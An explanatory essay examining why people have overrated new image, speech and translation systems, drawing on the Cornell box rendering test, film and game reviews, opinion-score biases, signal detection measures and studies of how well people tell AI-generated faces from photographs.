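# Why observers overrate new AI capabilities right after a salient improvement

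## What it means to overrate a new capability, and how it can be measured

Overrating a new capability means judging a new system's output to be closer to human work, or to reality, than it is. This pattern has recurred over several decades of computing. A machine's pictures, translations or speech improve sharply, observers announce that they now match the real thing, and some years later people find obvious faults in the same output. How far to trust any announcement that AI has caught up with people at some task depends partly on whether those first observers really misjudged what they saw and heard, and why.

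There are early verdicts of this kind for images, translation and speech. *An Experimental Evaluation of Computer Graphics Imagery* (Meyer, 1986) describes a test in which 20 people compared a small box-shaped room with a computer rendering of it. Nine picked the wrong one as the computer's, so the group did no better than guessing, although their written comments often mentioned fuzzy shadows in the rendering. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators, but cautioned that this did not mean it made no errors. In *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017), listeners gave Google's synthetic voice Tacotron 2 an average of 4.53 out of 5, against 4.58 for a professional speaker, even though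 the voice sometimes mispronounced words.

All three are contemporaneous judgments, meaning that people made them when the system was new, before better systems existed for comparison. In each case, somebody had already noted a flaw, or at least allowed for one. That does not prove that anyone overrated the systems, since human work has flaws too.

### What people mean by "indistinguishable"

People sometimes call graphics "photorealistic" only to express enthusiasm. A player who says it of this year's games may mean that they look far better than last year's. One commenter in the forum thread *Anybody else get completely complacent about computer graphics?* joked that "true photorealistic" graphics had by now arrived about ten times. People who use the word this way have not misjudged anything, because they are making no claim about reality that a test could contradict.

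A sincere belief that an output is the real thing, or that other people would think so, can be wrong, but it is poor evidence of what people could detect if they tried. *More human than human* (Sanders, Ueda and colleagues, 2019) studied realistic silicone face masks. In the researchers' earlier live experiment, only 5 of 160 people reported that a person nearby was wearing a mask, and 3 of those 5 needed prompting. When the researchers later showed people pairs of photographs, one of a mask and one of a face, and asked which was the mask, viewers with unlimited time were right about 80% of the time. These results show that people can overlook fakes in the street that they can usually detect when asked to look for them. The gap does not measure the effect of any single cause, because the settings differ in several ways, including that the passers-by had no reason to expect a mask and that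 it is awkward to tell a stranger that their face is false.

In the strictest sense, a claim about a capability describes the result of a blind test, where the judges do not know which item is which. A made image is photorealistic in this sense if viewers cannot tell it from a photograph under stated viewing conditions. The conditions matter a good deal. When Sanders and colleagues cut the viewing time to half a second, errors rose from 20% to 33%.

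In translation and many other tasks, such a result is usually called human parity, the claim that a system's output is as good as a human's on a stated test. Hassan and colleagues gave two definitions. The intuitive one is that a machine reaches parity if a bilingual person judges its translation equivalent to a human's. They adopted a statistical one, which requires that human judges' scores for the two sets of translations show no statistically significant difference. They limited their claim to one test set and one set of human translations, and said that the result might not carry over to other languages or kinds of text.

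The statistical definition is easier to meet when the test is small or insensitive. Eleven right answers out of twenty, the score in the rendering experiment, are consistent with pure guessing, but by the usual 95% standard they are also consistent with a group that would be right as much as 77% of the time in the long run. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) therefore asks reviewers to be wary when authors call two systems "equivalent" because a test found no significant difference. So a blind result can also be an overrating, even when its numbers are sound, if the test is too weak to reveal a difference that people could detect or the conclusion goes beyond the test's conditions.

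### When a judgment was too high

A retest can show that a sincere belief or a blind result was too high. It evaluates the same old output again, with later raters, other comparison systems or a stricter method. If people in the retest can tell the old output from human work, or rate it clearly lower than human work, the original judgment was an overrating. The retest must include a reference for comparison, such as a human translation, a recording or a photograph. If observers dismissed a system but a retest rates its old output level with the reference, they underrated it.

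A newer system's success is not evidence that observers overrated an earlier one. If listeners in 2017 could not tell a synthetic voice from a recording, that claim would still be accurate after a more expressive synthesizer appeared in 2025.

Later raters may notice flaws that people at the time could not. Juul, in *Are game graphics at a point of diminishing returns?*, suggests that the public gets used to the state of the art and becomes more discerning. Ferris (2016), in *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis*, likewise held that exposure to synthetic voices had raised people's expectations of them. If only experienced later viewers can spot a fake, then "viewers cannot tell" may have been true of viewers at the time, and the error was to treat it as a lasting property of the picture. The strongest evidence against an early claim is therefore a retest that uses a better method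 with raters from the same period. Retests by much later raters deserve more caution.

### Scoring samples one at a time

The standard tool for rating speech is the Mean Opinion Score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings of a sample. Listeners hear one sample at a time and rate it, usually on a scale from 1 to 5, with labels that might run from "very bad" to "very good". Translation researchers use a similar method. In the Microsoft test, bilingual raters saw a source text and a candidate translation and moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning.

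An opinion score looks like a fixed measurement, in the way a temperature is, and it isn't one. Raters tend to use the whole scale whatever the samples' quality, so a score depends on what else is in the test. Researchers call this range-equalizing bias. Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured it with samples from 187 sources, mostly synthetic voices and some human speech, which listeners had earlier rated in one large test. They asked new listeners to rate smaller and smaller groups from the top of that ranking. In the large test nobody had given the lowest mark to any sample from the best 11 sources. Listeners who heard only those 11 gave it many times. One synthetic voice lost 1.28 points, while the largest gain for any source in the new tests was 0.15 points, for a professional audiobook reader.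 (Cooper and Yamagishi suspect that the synthetic voice's original rank was unreliable, so the bias may not explain the whole fall.)

The same bias can make a new system seem better than it is. Bad samples fill the lower part of the scale and push the good ones together near the top, so a new voice that listeners hear among much worse ones can score about as well as human speech. Of the 55 possible pairs among those 11 sources, the scores showed a statistically significant difference for 25 in the small test but only 2 in the large one.

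A lower score in a later test therefore proves little unless that test also included human speech. Even then, the size of the gap needs careful interpretation, because a narrow range of good samples magnifies small differences. A reliable gap of any size still contradicts an early claim that the voice equalled a human one, because a narrow range can magnify a difference but not create one. If the claim was only that the voice came close, a bigger gap in a narrower test may just reflect the magnification. Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues go further, saying that opinion scores can't be meaningfully compared across papers or separate listening tests. The ITU (2016), the United Nations agency that sets telecommunications standards, has a recommendation on the minimum information that readers need to interpret such scores.

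### Comparing two samples side by side

In a preference test, a rater hears two versions of the same sentence and says which is better, or by how much. Direct comparison reveals finer differences than separate ratings do. For example, Shen and colleagues used both methods to evaluate Tacotron 2, and raters who heard its speech next to the human recordings preferred the human by a small but statistically significant margin.

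Preferring a machine's output is different from detecting that a machine produced it. A reader may prefer a machine's smooth translation to a person's stiff one without knowing which is which. A forced-choice test measures whether readers can tell.

### Telling real from fake

In a forced choice, the viewer sees a real item and a fake one together and must say which is which. Guessing gives 50% correct. Sanders and colleagues treat this as a Turing test for imitations in general. In Alan Turing's original proposal, a machine succeeded if a judge could not tell its conversation from a person's. The forced-choice format helps the viewer, who knows that one item is fake and can identify it by recognising the other as real. But a viewer can notice a difference between the items and still not know which one is fake. If the shadows are fuzzy in one picture and crisp in the other, for example, the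 viewer has to decide which kind a real lamp would cast.

Many studies instead show one item at a time and ask whether it is real or fake. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) classifies this as a yes/no task. The answers depend on both sensitivity (d′), which is how well the viewer can tell real items from fake ones, and response bias (β), which is how readily the viewer answers "real".

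In an invented example, Ana and Ben each see 100 photographs and 100 fakes, one at a time, and judge whether each is real. Ana favors neither answer, while Ben says "real" unless something strikes him as badly wrong.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs called "real" | 69 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| Fakes called "real" | 31 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| Correct answers overall | 69% | 62% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
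| Response bias (β) | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Expected score in a forced choice | 76% | 76% |

The fooling rate is the share of machine-made samples that people judge to be human-made. Ana and Ben are equally good at telling fakes from photographs, but Ben's fooling rate is more than twice Ana's. Judged by that rate alone, the fakes would seem excellent when tested on Ben and mediocre when tested on Ana.

The calculation starts from two rates: H, the share of photographs that the viewer calls real, and F, the share of fakes that the viewer calls real. The function z turns each rate into a distance from the middle of a normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations. Then

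d′ = z(H) − z(F)

For Ana this is 0.50 − (−0.50) = 1.0, and for Ben 1.48 − 0.50 = 0.98, the same within rounding. A d′ of zero would mean that the viewer cannot tell the two kinds apart at all. Response bias is

β = exp{[z(F)² − z(H)²] / 2}

which equals 1 for a viewer with no leaning and drops below 1 for one who leans towards "real". If Ana and Ben saw the items in pairs, Ben's leaning would no longer matter, since he would only have to pick the more convincing of the two, and the theory predicts the same 76% for both. All this assumes that the impressions made by photographs and by fakes each follow a normal curve with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as the shakier half of that assumption.

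A retest of old fakes also needs to include real photographs. If people have grown suspicious of pictures in general, they will call more of both "fake", and the fooling rate will fall even though nobody has become better at telling the two apart. Researchers can detect this only from the answers to the real photographs.

### Novelty focus as a hypothesis

If a retest shows that an early judgment was too high, one possible reason is novelty focus, which means judging a system mainly by what has just improved and giving too little weight to the flaws that remain. For example, a listener used to buzzing synthetic voices might notice how clean a new one sounds and overlook a misplaced stress. This explanation is plausible but still a hypothesis, and a high early judgment does not show what the judge was paying attention to.

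There are other possible explanations for why early observers overrated the new system. Mills (1985), in *Image Synthesis*, argued that people judge a picture's realism more against other pictures of their period than against the visible world. He retold a story in which a patron complained to the painter John Constable that the grass in a landscape was not the conventional brown of an old violin, and Constable laid a violin on the lawn to show the difference. On this view, the early observers were comparing the new system with older ones, whatever aspect they attended to. Juul's idea that the public keeps refining its eye would mean that the early observers could not see the faults at all. Or the test may have been too easy. Ferris noted that small errors that pass in a short sentence become grating over longer listening.

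These accounts predict different things. If novelty focus was the cause, raters at the time would have marked the output down once somebody asked them about the neglected aspect, and the faults that later raters find should cluster in whatever had not just improved. If untrained eyes and ears were the cause, asking would have made little difference. The 1986 rendering test is weak evidence against that account, because its viewers also rated how well the shadows matched and often remarked that the rendered ones were fuzzy. If contrast with older systems was the cause, people who had never encountered those systems should have been less impressed. If the test was too easy, a longer or harder one would have lowered the same raters' verdict that same week, without any hint about where to look.

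## Computer-rendered images, from the Cornell box to digital portraits

Rendering means computing a picture from a description of a scene's shapes, surfaces and lights. The 1986 rendering test is one of the few times researchers put such a picture beside the real scene and asked people to choose between them.

### The Cornell box

Meyer and four colleagues at Cornell University built a cube with an open front and a lamp in its ceiling to test radiosity, a rendering method that calculates how light bounces between matte surfaces. They tested the method in two ways. First, they measured the light at 25 points across the open side and compared the readings with the method's predictions. The predictions were typically within 7% of the readings, which was about the precision of the measurements.

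To test the picture on viewers, the team then gave the cube one red wall and one blue, put two blocks inside it, and displayed a computed picture of the same scene on a 20-inch television monitor. They aimed one view camera at the cube and another at the monitor. A view camera is a large camera whose lens projects an image onto a sheet of ground glass at the back. The viewers sat in the dark about two feet from the cameras and compared the two small, upside-down images. Ten of the 20 viewers worked in Cornell's graphics laboratory and had long experience of judging such pictures, and the other ten had little or none. The team reported only the combined score of nine wrong answers, so we don't know whether the experts did better.

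The arrangement hid many cues that could have distinguished the rendering from the real cube. The cameras turned the cube into a flat image too, so viewers were comparing two pictures and could not use both eyes to judge depth. Normally each eye sees an object from a slightly different position, and the brain reads depth from the difference. Barbour and Meyer (1992), in *Visual cues and pictorial limitations for computer generated photo-realistic images*, cite a calculation that this cue works out to 495 yards, so it would easily have exposed a flat picture of a box in the same room. The ground glass and the extra lenses in front of it also blurred both images slightly, which Meyer's team acknowledged made flaws less obvious. The monitor could not show the ceiling lamp convincingly, so the team covered it with a flap across the top of the opening. They had also painted every surface with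 flat house paint, which scatters light almost evenly, as the radiosity method assumes, so viewers saw no polished metal, cloth or skin.

Meier (2009), in *An evaluation of the quality of contemporary ray tracing methods*, considered the matte surfaces the experiment's greatest flaw because real scenes rarely contain such materials. Meier built a new scene with carpet, a ceiling tile and an incandescent bulb, but judged the rendering against the photograph subjectively, so the study produced no score to compare with the earlier nine out of twenty.

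Even through the glass, people saw differences. On average they rated the overall match between good and excellent, but the shadows slightly below good. Many said that the shadows were fuzzy and that the rendered ceiling was too bright in the corners. Both faults probably came from shortcuts in the calculation. The program may have divided the surfaces too coarsely for crisp shadows, and it treated the lamp as shining equally in all directions. The team already knew that the lamp's light varied with direction. In their measurements of the empty white cube, accounting for this had cut the error from 18% to under 4%.

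The 1986 result is reasonable as a claim about two small, flat, slightly blurred images of a matte box, allowing for how few people took part. Meyer and his colleagues called it a first step and proposed tests with other ways of viewing and more complex scenes. Six years later, Barbour and Meyer described the match as successful "under restricted viewing conditions". Anyone who concluded that computers could now render a room would have overrated the result.

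### Solving realism one piece at a time

Most rooms were beyond the computers of the time. In *Assembling Reality*, Manovich (1992) called the realism of computer graphics "highly uneven", because researchers had solved some problems and not others. An animator could easily make the shape of a face but not the hair, plastic or metal but not leather, and a bird's flight but not a frog's jump. Which problems researchers worked on depended a lot on who was paying. Flight simulators needed landscapes, for instance, so the builders of military training equipment put a lot of work into clouds and mountains.

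Manovich also noticed that animators showed off whatever was new. In the early 1980s they could draw only crude solid shapes, so they filled their films with grids and rapid movement into the distance to create a strong sense of depth. By the end of the decade they could buy software for smooth shading, surface textures and shadows. The grids then disappeared, and objects began to drift sideways through shallow space. Manovich attributed this to competition among companies, which won clients with effects their rivals did not yet have and so designed their animations around the latest algorithm.

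This is a second route to novelty focus. If the makers of a demonstration build it around what has just improved and leave out what they still can't do, even an attentive audience will judge it mainly by the improvement.

Manovich drew on the film theorist Jean-Louis Comolli, who argued that each advance in cinema, such as sound or color, showed viewers how unrealistic the previous image had been and reminded them that the current one would come to look unrealistic too. In *Learning to see quality*, Michet describes seeing the flaws in older games without being reminded that newer ones would also look dated. Michet, who has worked in games for many years, remembers thinking several times in childhood that a game looked just like reality and that graphics would never need to improve. One of those games was *Jedi Knight: Jedi Academy*, whose characters now seem to Michet to move like puppets.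 Michet still notices the same thought when playing new big-budget games. Michet's explanation is that each period has an expensive, highly detailed style that "wears the crown of realism", and people accept it as realistic until a costlier style replaces it. These are memories, partly from childhood, so they show that a person can sincerely hold such a belief but not how common it was.

### Claims about a game and a film

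Published reviews are better evidence because they have dates. *Final Fantasy VIII*, a 1999 role-playing game for Sony's PlayStation, included film sequences that the studio had rendered in advance. In October 1999, RPGFan's reviewer wrote that these sequences surpassed "anything that came before in any medium", which would include every earlier film. The same reviewer found the characters in the battle scenes "quite pixilated". RPGFan's earlier review of the Japanese version, from April 1999, praised the unprecedented emotion in the characters' faces but noted that some of the film sequences were grainy and the characters blocky.

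The game's publisher, Square, then backed a feature film, *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, with an entirely computer-generated cast meant to look human. It opened in July 2001 after four years' work by about 200 people. The strongest claims for it came before anyone outside the studio had seen the whole film. In late 2000 Ebert, in *Not too hard on the eyes*, published a still of the heroine's eyes and wrote that for most filmgoers they were "as real as any other eyes in the movies". Shortly before the release, Lemley wrote in *Virtual You*, in the science magazine *Discover*, that people would soon be unable to tell a real person on screen from a simulated one. Lemley had watched a 17-minute preview and put the characters at 95% of the way to perfect. Hoyt Yeatman, a visual-effects supervisor at Disney, told him that the real test would be to show a computer-animated person and a real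 one on screen together without anyone being able to tell which was which. Yeatman expected that to happen within a year.

The film's producer, Chris Lee, went further while promoting it. He said in CNN's *"Final Fantasy" Introduces New Breed of Actor* (2001) that the characters were so realistic that "we sometimes mistake them for human beings".

Reviewers of the finished film disagreed with him. Ebert (2001) admired the film and found its heroine lifelike, but wrote in his review, *Final Fantasy*, that he did not believe "for an instant" that she was a real human. Keyes (2001), in a review also titled *Final Fantasy*, thought it easy to tell that the characters were not flesh and blood. But he erred in the other direction, guessing that this was probably the best filmmakers could do without a major breakthrough.

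Ebert's two verdicts are useful because they came from one observer less than a year apart. He based the first on a photograph of a pair of eyes and two trailers, and the second on a full-length film with moving, talking characters. He may have become a little more discerning in those months, but his verdict more likely changed because the film was a much harder test.

### Did anyone mean it literally?

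For the game, such praise was largely a figure of speech, not evidence of overrating. RPGFan's October reviewer conceded that the PlayStation's 3D limitations were "on full display", but thought that the art direction more than made up for them. GameSurge's reviewer saw plenty of pixelation and excused it as "more or less expected these days". Both had noticed the flaws and made allowances for them. The nearest thing to a literal claim is in an undated GameSpot review by a player, who wrote that in the film sequences "it may appear that you're watching real life actors", but this is a tentative remark from one person.

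The press used words like "photorealistic" just as loosely about the film. The Los Angeles Times review *'Final Fantasy' Sticks to Game Plan* (2001) described its cast as "photorealistic human beings" but said a few lines later that anyone who found them indistinguishable from real people "has been drinking too much dandelion wine". Savlov (2001), in *Final Fantasy*, did write of animation so advanced that it was virtually impossible to tell an actor from a simulation, but as the set-up to a joke about a sequel to *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*. Counting every use of "photorealistic" in old reviews as a mistake would therefore greatly overstate the number of mistakes.

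The objection fails for the forecasts, because Yeatman named a test and a date, which people don't do when speaking figuratively. Others also took the prospect seriously. The actor Tom Hanks, quoted in *Hanks Fears Hollywood Stars To Be Replaced By Robots* (2001), was "very troubled" by digital actors and said they were going to happen. The Guardian's *Let me be your fantasy* (2001) suggested that the film might help make actors' strikes irrelevant. Its author later added a note that studios had instead kept virtual actors cartoon-like or used them as extras.

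So in 2001 informed observers mostly saw that the characters fell short, but misjudged how much this mattered. Lemley had noticed in the preview that the skin was a little too opaque and the faces slightly too stiff, and he counted these flaws among the last 5%. The reviewer in Alternate Ending's *Just remember the uncanny valley* (2015) thought the stiffness ruined the film. The reviewer found the characters photorealistic in a still shot, apart from their flat, matte eyes, but called them "living nightmares" in motion because their jaws moved while their cheeks stayed rigid.

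Novelty focus would predict roughly this pattern. Skin detail had just improved, and CNN's reporter listed the freckles, blemishes and veins. The 2015 reviewer also picked out a vein, on an old scientist's scalp, but complained that it never moved. The studio's lead character designer told Lemley that old people were easier to create because all the detail in their skin made faults in the head's shape or movement less noticeable. But the 2015 reviewer was hostile and is only one person, and had 14 more years of computer animation to compare the film with, so contrast with other systems could explain the harsher verdict equally well.

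### Did old screens hide the flaws?

A second objection is that early viewers were right about what they saw, because their screens hid the faults. Michet raises this possibility after copying some old DVDs to a computer. Years before, the films had looked superb on a low-resolution television, but on a modern monitor they looked blurred and full of odd artifacts, although the data on the discs was presumably the same. Michet can't tell how much of the difference is due to the screen and how much to a change in the viewer.

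Older screens don't seem to fully explain why early viewers found these images realistic. Reviewers of *Final Fantasy VIII* saw pixels, blocks and grain on the screens of their day, and people watched *The Spirits Within* in cinemas. If a game did look real because it was played on a 1999 television, the early viewers made no mistake, and a fair retest would need the old television as well as the old game.

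*How Realistic is Photorealistic?* (Holmes, 2015), an undergraduate thesis, reports tests of how well people could tell photographs of faces from renderings when the image quality was reduced. Shrinking the pictures from 600 pixels on the longer side to 100 lowered sensitivity (d′) only from 1.68 to 1.45. Lowering the contrast had a larger effect in a separate experiment, where sensitivity was 2.03 at full contrast, 1.77 at half and 0.98 at a tenth. Low resolution alone would therefore not have hidden much from someone asked to look for fakes, though very low contrast might have. The experiments used still images and did not reproduce the glow and smear of an old television, so they weaken the objection but don't rule it out.

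Holmes also tested what people could tell from part of a face when the rest was faded out. With only the eyes at normal contrast, viewers' sensitivity was 0.94, little more than half their sensitivity with the whole face at the same size. Ebert's evidence was a photograph of the heroine's eyes, which are harder to judge alone than as part of a whole face.

### Digital portraits

Holmes, Banks and Farid published the main experiments from that thesis in *Assessing and Improving the Identification of Computer-Generated Portraits* (2016). They studied the problem because some American prosecutions can depend on whether an image is a photograph. They collected 30 high-quality rendered faces from artists' websites, most of them made in 2014 or later, and paired each with a photograph of a person of similar age, sex, race and pose. They then evened out brightness and contrast across all 60 portraits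 so that nobody could tell the two kinds apart by those alone.

Two hundred and fifty people recruited online saw the portraits one at a time, at various sizes, and said whether each was a photograph or computer-generated. They had to wait three seconds before answering. Another 250 people did the same task after looking through 20 other portraits, half of them rendered, with the right answer under each.

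Holmes and colleagues scored response bias in the opposite direction from the formula given earlier, so on their scale a β above 1 means a leaning towards "photograph". Their figure of 2.46 for viewers without examples would be about 0.4 on the earlier scale, so the average viewer was roughly as lenient as Ben in the invented example. The percentages below, from Holmes's thesis, are ranges across the six picture sizes.

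| | Without examples | After 20 labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs called photographs | 91–92% | 79–87% |
| Renderings called photographs | 34–48% | 20–33% |
| Average sensitivity (d′) | 1.64 | 1.73 |
| Average bias towards "photograph" (β) | 2.46 | 1.51 |

(The 1.51 may be a slip. The paper's own figures for the six sizes average 1.26, and the thesis gives 1.25. The bias fell steeply in any case.)

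The fooling rate alone understates how well people in 2015 could spot a good rendering. At the smallest size, they took nearly half of the renderings for photographs, but their sensitivity was 1.64, well above zero. By the theory described earlier, the same people would pick the photograph out of a pair about 88% of the time. They were fooled so often because they answered "photograph" unless they saw a large difference.

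The labelled examples support this reading. They hardly improved viewers' sensitivity, which would have jumped if the examples had taught them to tell renderings from photographs. Instead, viewers demanded less evidence before calling a face artificial, so they caught more renderings but also wrongly rejected more photographs. At 500 pixels the fooling rate fell from about 39% to about 20%, although the renderings were the same. Much of the renderings' apparent quality had therefore come from viewers' leniency.

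That leniency was reasonable, because in 2015 nearly every lifelike face people saw in a picture was a photograph. A viewer who assumed so would seldom be wrong outside an experiment in which half the faces were fake. The examples also did more than change how lenient people were. At the largest size, sensitivity rose from 1.68 to 1.91, so people who could see fine detail probably learned something about what to look for. Participants had little reason to try hard, since they earned 50 cents whatever their score, and Holmes and colleagues regard the results as a lower limit on what people can do.

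Judging portraits without being given the answers had no such effect. In the group that saw no examples, sensitivity was 1.63 over the first half of the test and 1.64 over the second, after each person had already judged 30 portraits. This casts some doubt on the idea that the public becomes more discerning just by getting used to better images. However, the exposure lasted only a few minutes, and people who play games for years do get answers of a kind, because they know they are watching a game.

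Farid and Mary Bravo had run an earlier study using portraits rendered before 2010. Holmes and colleagues give the sensitivity in that study as 2.46, equivalent to about 96% correct in a forced choice, with a bias of 2.37. (Holmes's thesis gives the sensitivity as 2.32, a small difference.) The two studies used different pictures and different viewers, and neither retested old images, so the fall from 2.46 to about 1.6 or 1.7 is only a rough measure of progress. Most of the fall probably reflects better rendering, since viewers were almost equally lenient in both studies.

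The earlier figure also bears on Yeatman's forecast. Years after 2002, ordinary viewers could still identify most rendered faces, even in still portraits, where no unnatural movement could give them away. These were artists' pictures from the web, and a film studio with a large budget may have done better. By 2015 the gap had narrowed a good deal but not closed, at least for faces modelled by hand rather than those that neural networks would soon produce. It had narrowed less for some viewers than for others, and about one in eight still scored above 2.5 without any examples.

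## AI-generated pictures and faces called photorealistic

A neural network can learn to make pictures from a large collection of existing ones, without a description of surfaces and lamps. A text-to-image system produces a new picture to match a written description. Three well-known papers on such systems, from 2016, 2021 and 2022, have the word "photorealistic" in their titles. If viewers had been unable to tell the first system's pictures from photographs, the later systems would have had little left to improve.

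### Three paper titles

*StackGAN* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2016) described a system that turned sentences about birds and flowers into pictures 256 pixels square. Earlier systems that worked from a sentence alone had produced plausible pictures only at 64 pixels square. StackGAN used two generative adversarial networks (GANs) in sequence. In a GAN, one neural network makes pictures while a second tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. The first GAN sketched rough shapes and colors, and the second enlarged the sketch and added details such as a beak.

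To measure quality, they ran 30,000 of the pictures through a program that classifies images and calculated an Inception score:

score = exp{average of KL[p(y|x) ‖ p(y)]}

Here p(y|x) is the probability that the program assigns to each label y for a picture x, p(y) is the average of those probabilities over all the pictures, and KL measures how far apart the two are. The score is high if the program gives one label a high probability for each picture and the labels vary widely across pictures. A picture of a bird with a smeared wing can still contribute to a high score if the program gives one species a high probability. StackGAN scored 3.70 on birds, against 2.88 and 3.62 for two earlier systems. Ten people also ranked the systems' pictures and on average ranked StackGAN's best, but neither the score nor the ranking compared the pictures with photographs.

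StackGAN's flaws are obvious now, and Zhang and colleagues reported some of them at the time. Their appendix shows birds and flowers with the wrong basic shape or color, usually because the first network made a poor sketch. They also acknowledged that image quality dropped in scenes with several objects.

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, used a diffusion model, which learns to turn pure noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps. Raters saw two generated pictures, again 256 pixels square, and chose the more photorealistic one. They preferred GLIDE's pictures to those of DALL-E, an earlier OpenAI system, 87% of the time. This test had no photographs either. DALL-E's compression blurred its pictures, so Nichol and colleagues also put GLIDE's through the same compression. The preference for GLIDE fell to 66%, which means more than half of its lead had come from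 sharpness and fine detail.

The word "Towards" in the full title is a fair hedge, because GLIDE struggled with unusual requests. The paper shows the model's failed attempts at a cat with eight legs and a car with triangular wheels.

In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested their system, Google's Imagen, against photographs. Imagen made pictures 1,024 pixels square, but the test used pictures 256 pixels square. Raters saw a photograph beside a picture Imagen had made from the photograph's caption, and chose the one that looked more real. They chose Imagen's picture 39.5% of the time, where 50% would have meant no preference. The figure rose to 43.9% when captions that mentioned people were excluded. (The paper's text gives both figures as 0.3 points lower than its table.) Saharia and colleagues wrote that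 Imagen had "serious limitations when generating images depicting people".

The nine sample pictures at the front of the Imagen paper contain no people. They include a corgi in a house made of sushi and a brain riding a rocket to the moon. Saharia and colleagues called all nine photorealistic to distinguish them from pictures in an artistic style. Used this way, the word describes a style, so it can apply to a picture even if nobody believes the scene happened. The selection also resembles a habit Manovich noticed among animators, who built their demonstrations around what they could already do. Saharia and colleagues also worried that Imagen's pictures of people reflected social biases, which may have been another reason to leave people out.

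Anyone who took these titles literally overrated the systems. Imagen's raters picked the real photograph over the generated picture about 60% of the time, even though the pictures were small. Raters also strongly preferred Imagen to GLIDE, so GLIDE would almost certainly have done worse against photographs, and StackGAN worse still. The researchers knew about many of the flaws, so failing to notice them is a poor explanation for the titles. But a comparison with the previous system mostly measures what has just improved, and a paper based on such a comparison can encourage novelty focus in its readers even when it openly reports the remaining flaws.

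### Faces that people took for photographs

Claims about faces have held up much better. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, tested 400 faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN that makes portraits of people who don't exist, and matched each with a photograph of a real person of similar age, race, gender and overall appearance. Online, 315 people each saw 128 faces, one at a time, and judged whether each was real. Half were. They were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

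*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed the data by race and found that people had noticed a difference in the White faces but misread it. They judged 69.5% of the White AI faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the photographed White faces. Sensitivity (d′) was −0.59, where a negative value means viewers sort the faces in the wrong direction. For all other faces, the two rates were almost equal, at about 51%.

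Miller and colleagues think this happened because about 69% of the faces used to train StyleGAN2 were White, and because such systems produce faces close to the average, which look familiar. Viewers took that familiarity as a sign that a face was real. The generated faces differed from photographs in ways people could perceive, and a machine-learning program that used such differences told the two apart with high accuracy.

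The simple format helped the fakes pass as real. Farid explains in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* that a StyleGAN portrait typically shows one person from the neck up, facing forward, against a nondescript background. Anyone who looked closely might still find mismatched earrings or an impossible structure behind the shoulder, but the researchers had screened out pictures with obvious faults, as someone choosing a fake profile picture would.

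### What a few minutes of training can do

Nightingale and Farid also report that accuracy rose to 59.0% among 219 new people who were given a short lesson in the typical faults of synthetic faces and told after every face whether they had been right. That is better than guessing, but people scrolling through social media don't get such feedback.

In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) tried a training session of about five minutes with faces from a newer system, StyleGAN3. The participants were people of typical ability and "super-recognizers", who score far above average on face-recognition tests. Each person saw 80 photographs and 80 AI faces, one at a time for up to ten seconds. Before this, separate groups had the training, in which they saw six AI faces with the faults pointed out, such as a tooth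 in the middle of the mouth or an odd hairline, practised on other faces with feedback, and looked at the faulty examples again. In a second experiment, other volunteers saw the faces in pairs and chose the fake.

| | Typical, untrained | Typical, trained | Super-recognizers, untrained | Super-recognizers, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI faces identified as fake | 31% | 51% | 41% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | −0.49 | −0.07 | 0.02 | 0.74 |
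| Leaning towards "real" (C) | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Correct when faces came in pairs | 42% | 48% | 54% | 64% |

(C is another measure of response bias, equal to zero for someone with no leaning.)

Roughly half of the rise from 31% to 51% came from trained viewers becoming readier to say "fake", rather than from greater skill. This estimate uses the formulas for d′ and C. If typical viewers had lost their leaning towards "real" but kept a sensitivity of −0.49, they would have caught about 40% of the fakes. The change in leaning also accounts for roughly half of the super-recognizers' rise.

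The other half was a real change in people's ability to tell the faces apart. The test with pairs supports this, because a leaning toward one answer makes no difference there, and typical viewers still gained 6 points and super-recognizers 10. Typical viewers went from reliably below chance before training to about chance afterwards. They stopped trusting the fakes more than the photographs, but they still couldn't tell which was which. Only the trained super-recognizers could, and they still chose the wrong face in more than a third of the pairs.

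This result differs from the earlier one for rendered portraits, where labelled examples mainly changed how lenient viewers were. Gray and colleagues named specific faults, which may be why their viewers learned more. Their trained viewers also spent longer on each face. Those of typical ability took about 3.0 seconds, compared with 1.6 for an untrained group. The extra time alone probably doesn't explain the gain, because a second untrained group of typical ability took 2.3 seconds and did no better than the first.

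The training improved typical viewers' detection by more than 10 points for 47 of the 80 AI faces, so it didn't work only on a few badly made ones. But it depends on the faces having faults to find, and Gray and colleagues expect training to help less as generators improve.

Longer training can help people judge more varied pictures. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which US government analysts judged real and AI-generated images before and after a 30-minute lesson. An expert talked them through patterns in 50 AI-generated images and seven real ones, and they became better at telling the two apart.

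### Would people see through the old pictures now?

The best test would be to show the same AI pictures to comparable groups of people every few years, but no published study seems to have done this. The closest is another experiment by Miller and colleagues, who showed Nightingale and Farid's White faces to 124 new people. These participants judged 65.9% of the AI faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human, with a sensitivity of −0.49, so the original finding held, at least over a year or so. The share of AI faces judged human was slightly lower than the earlier 69.5%, but this is little evidence that people had learned to spot them, because the second group consisted entirely of White Americans and the first did not. The viewers who mistook the most AI faces for real ones also tended to be the most confident.

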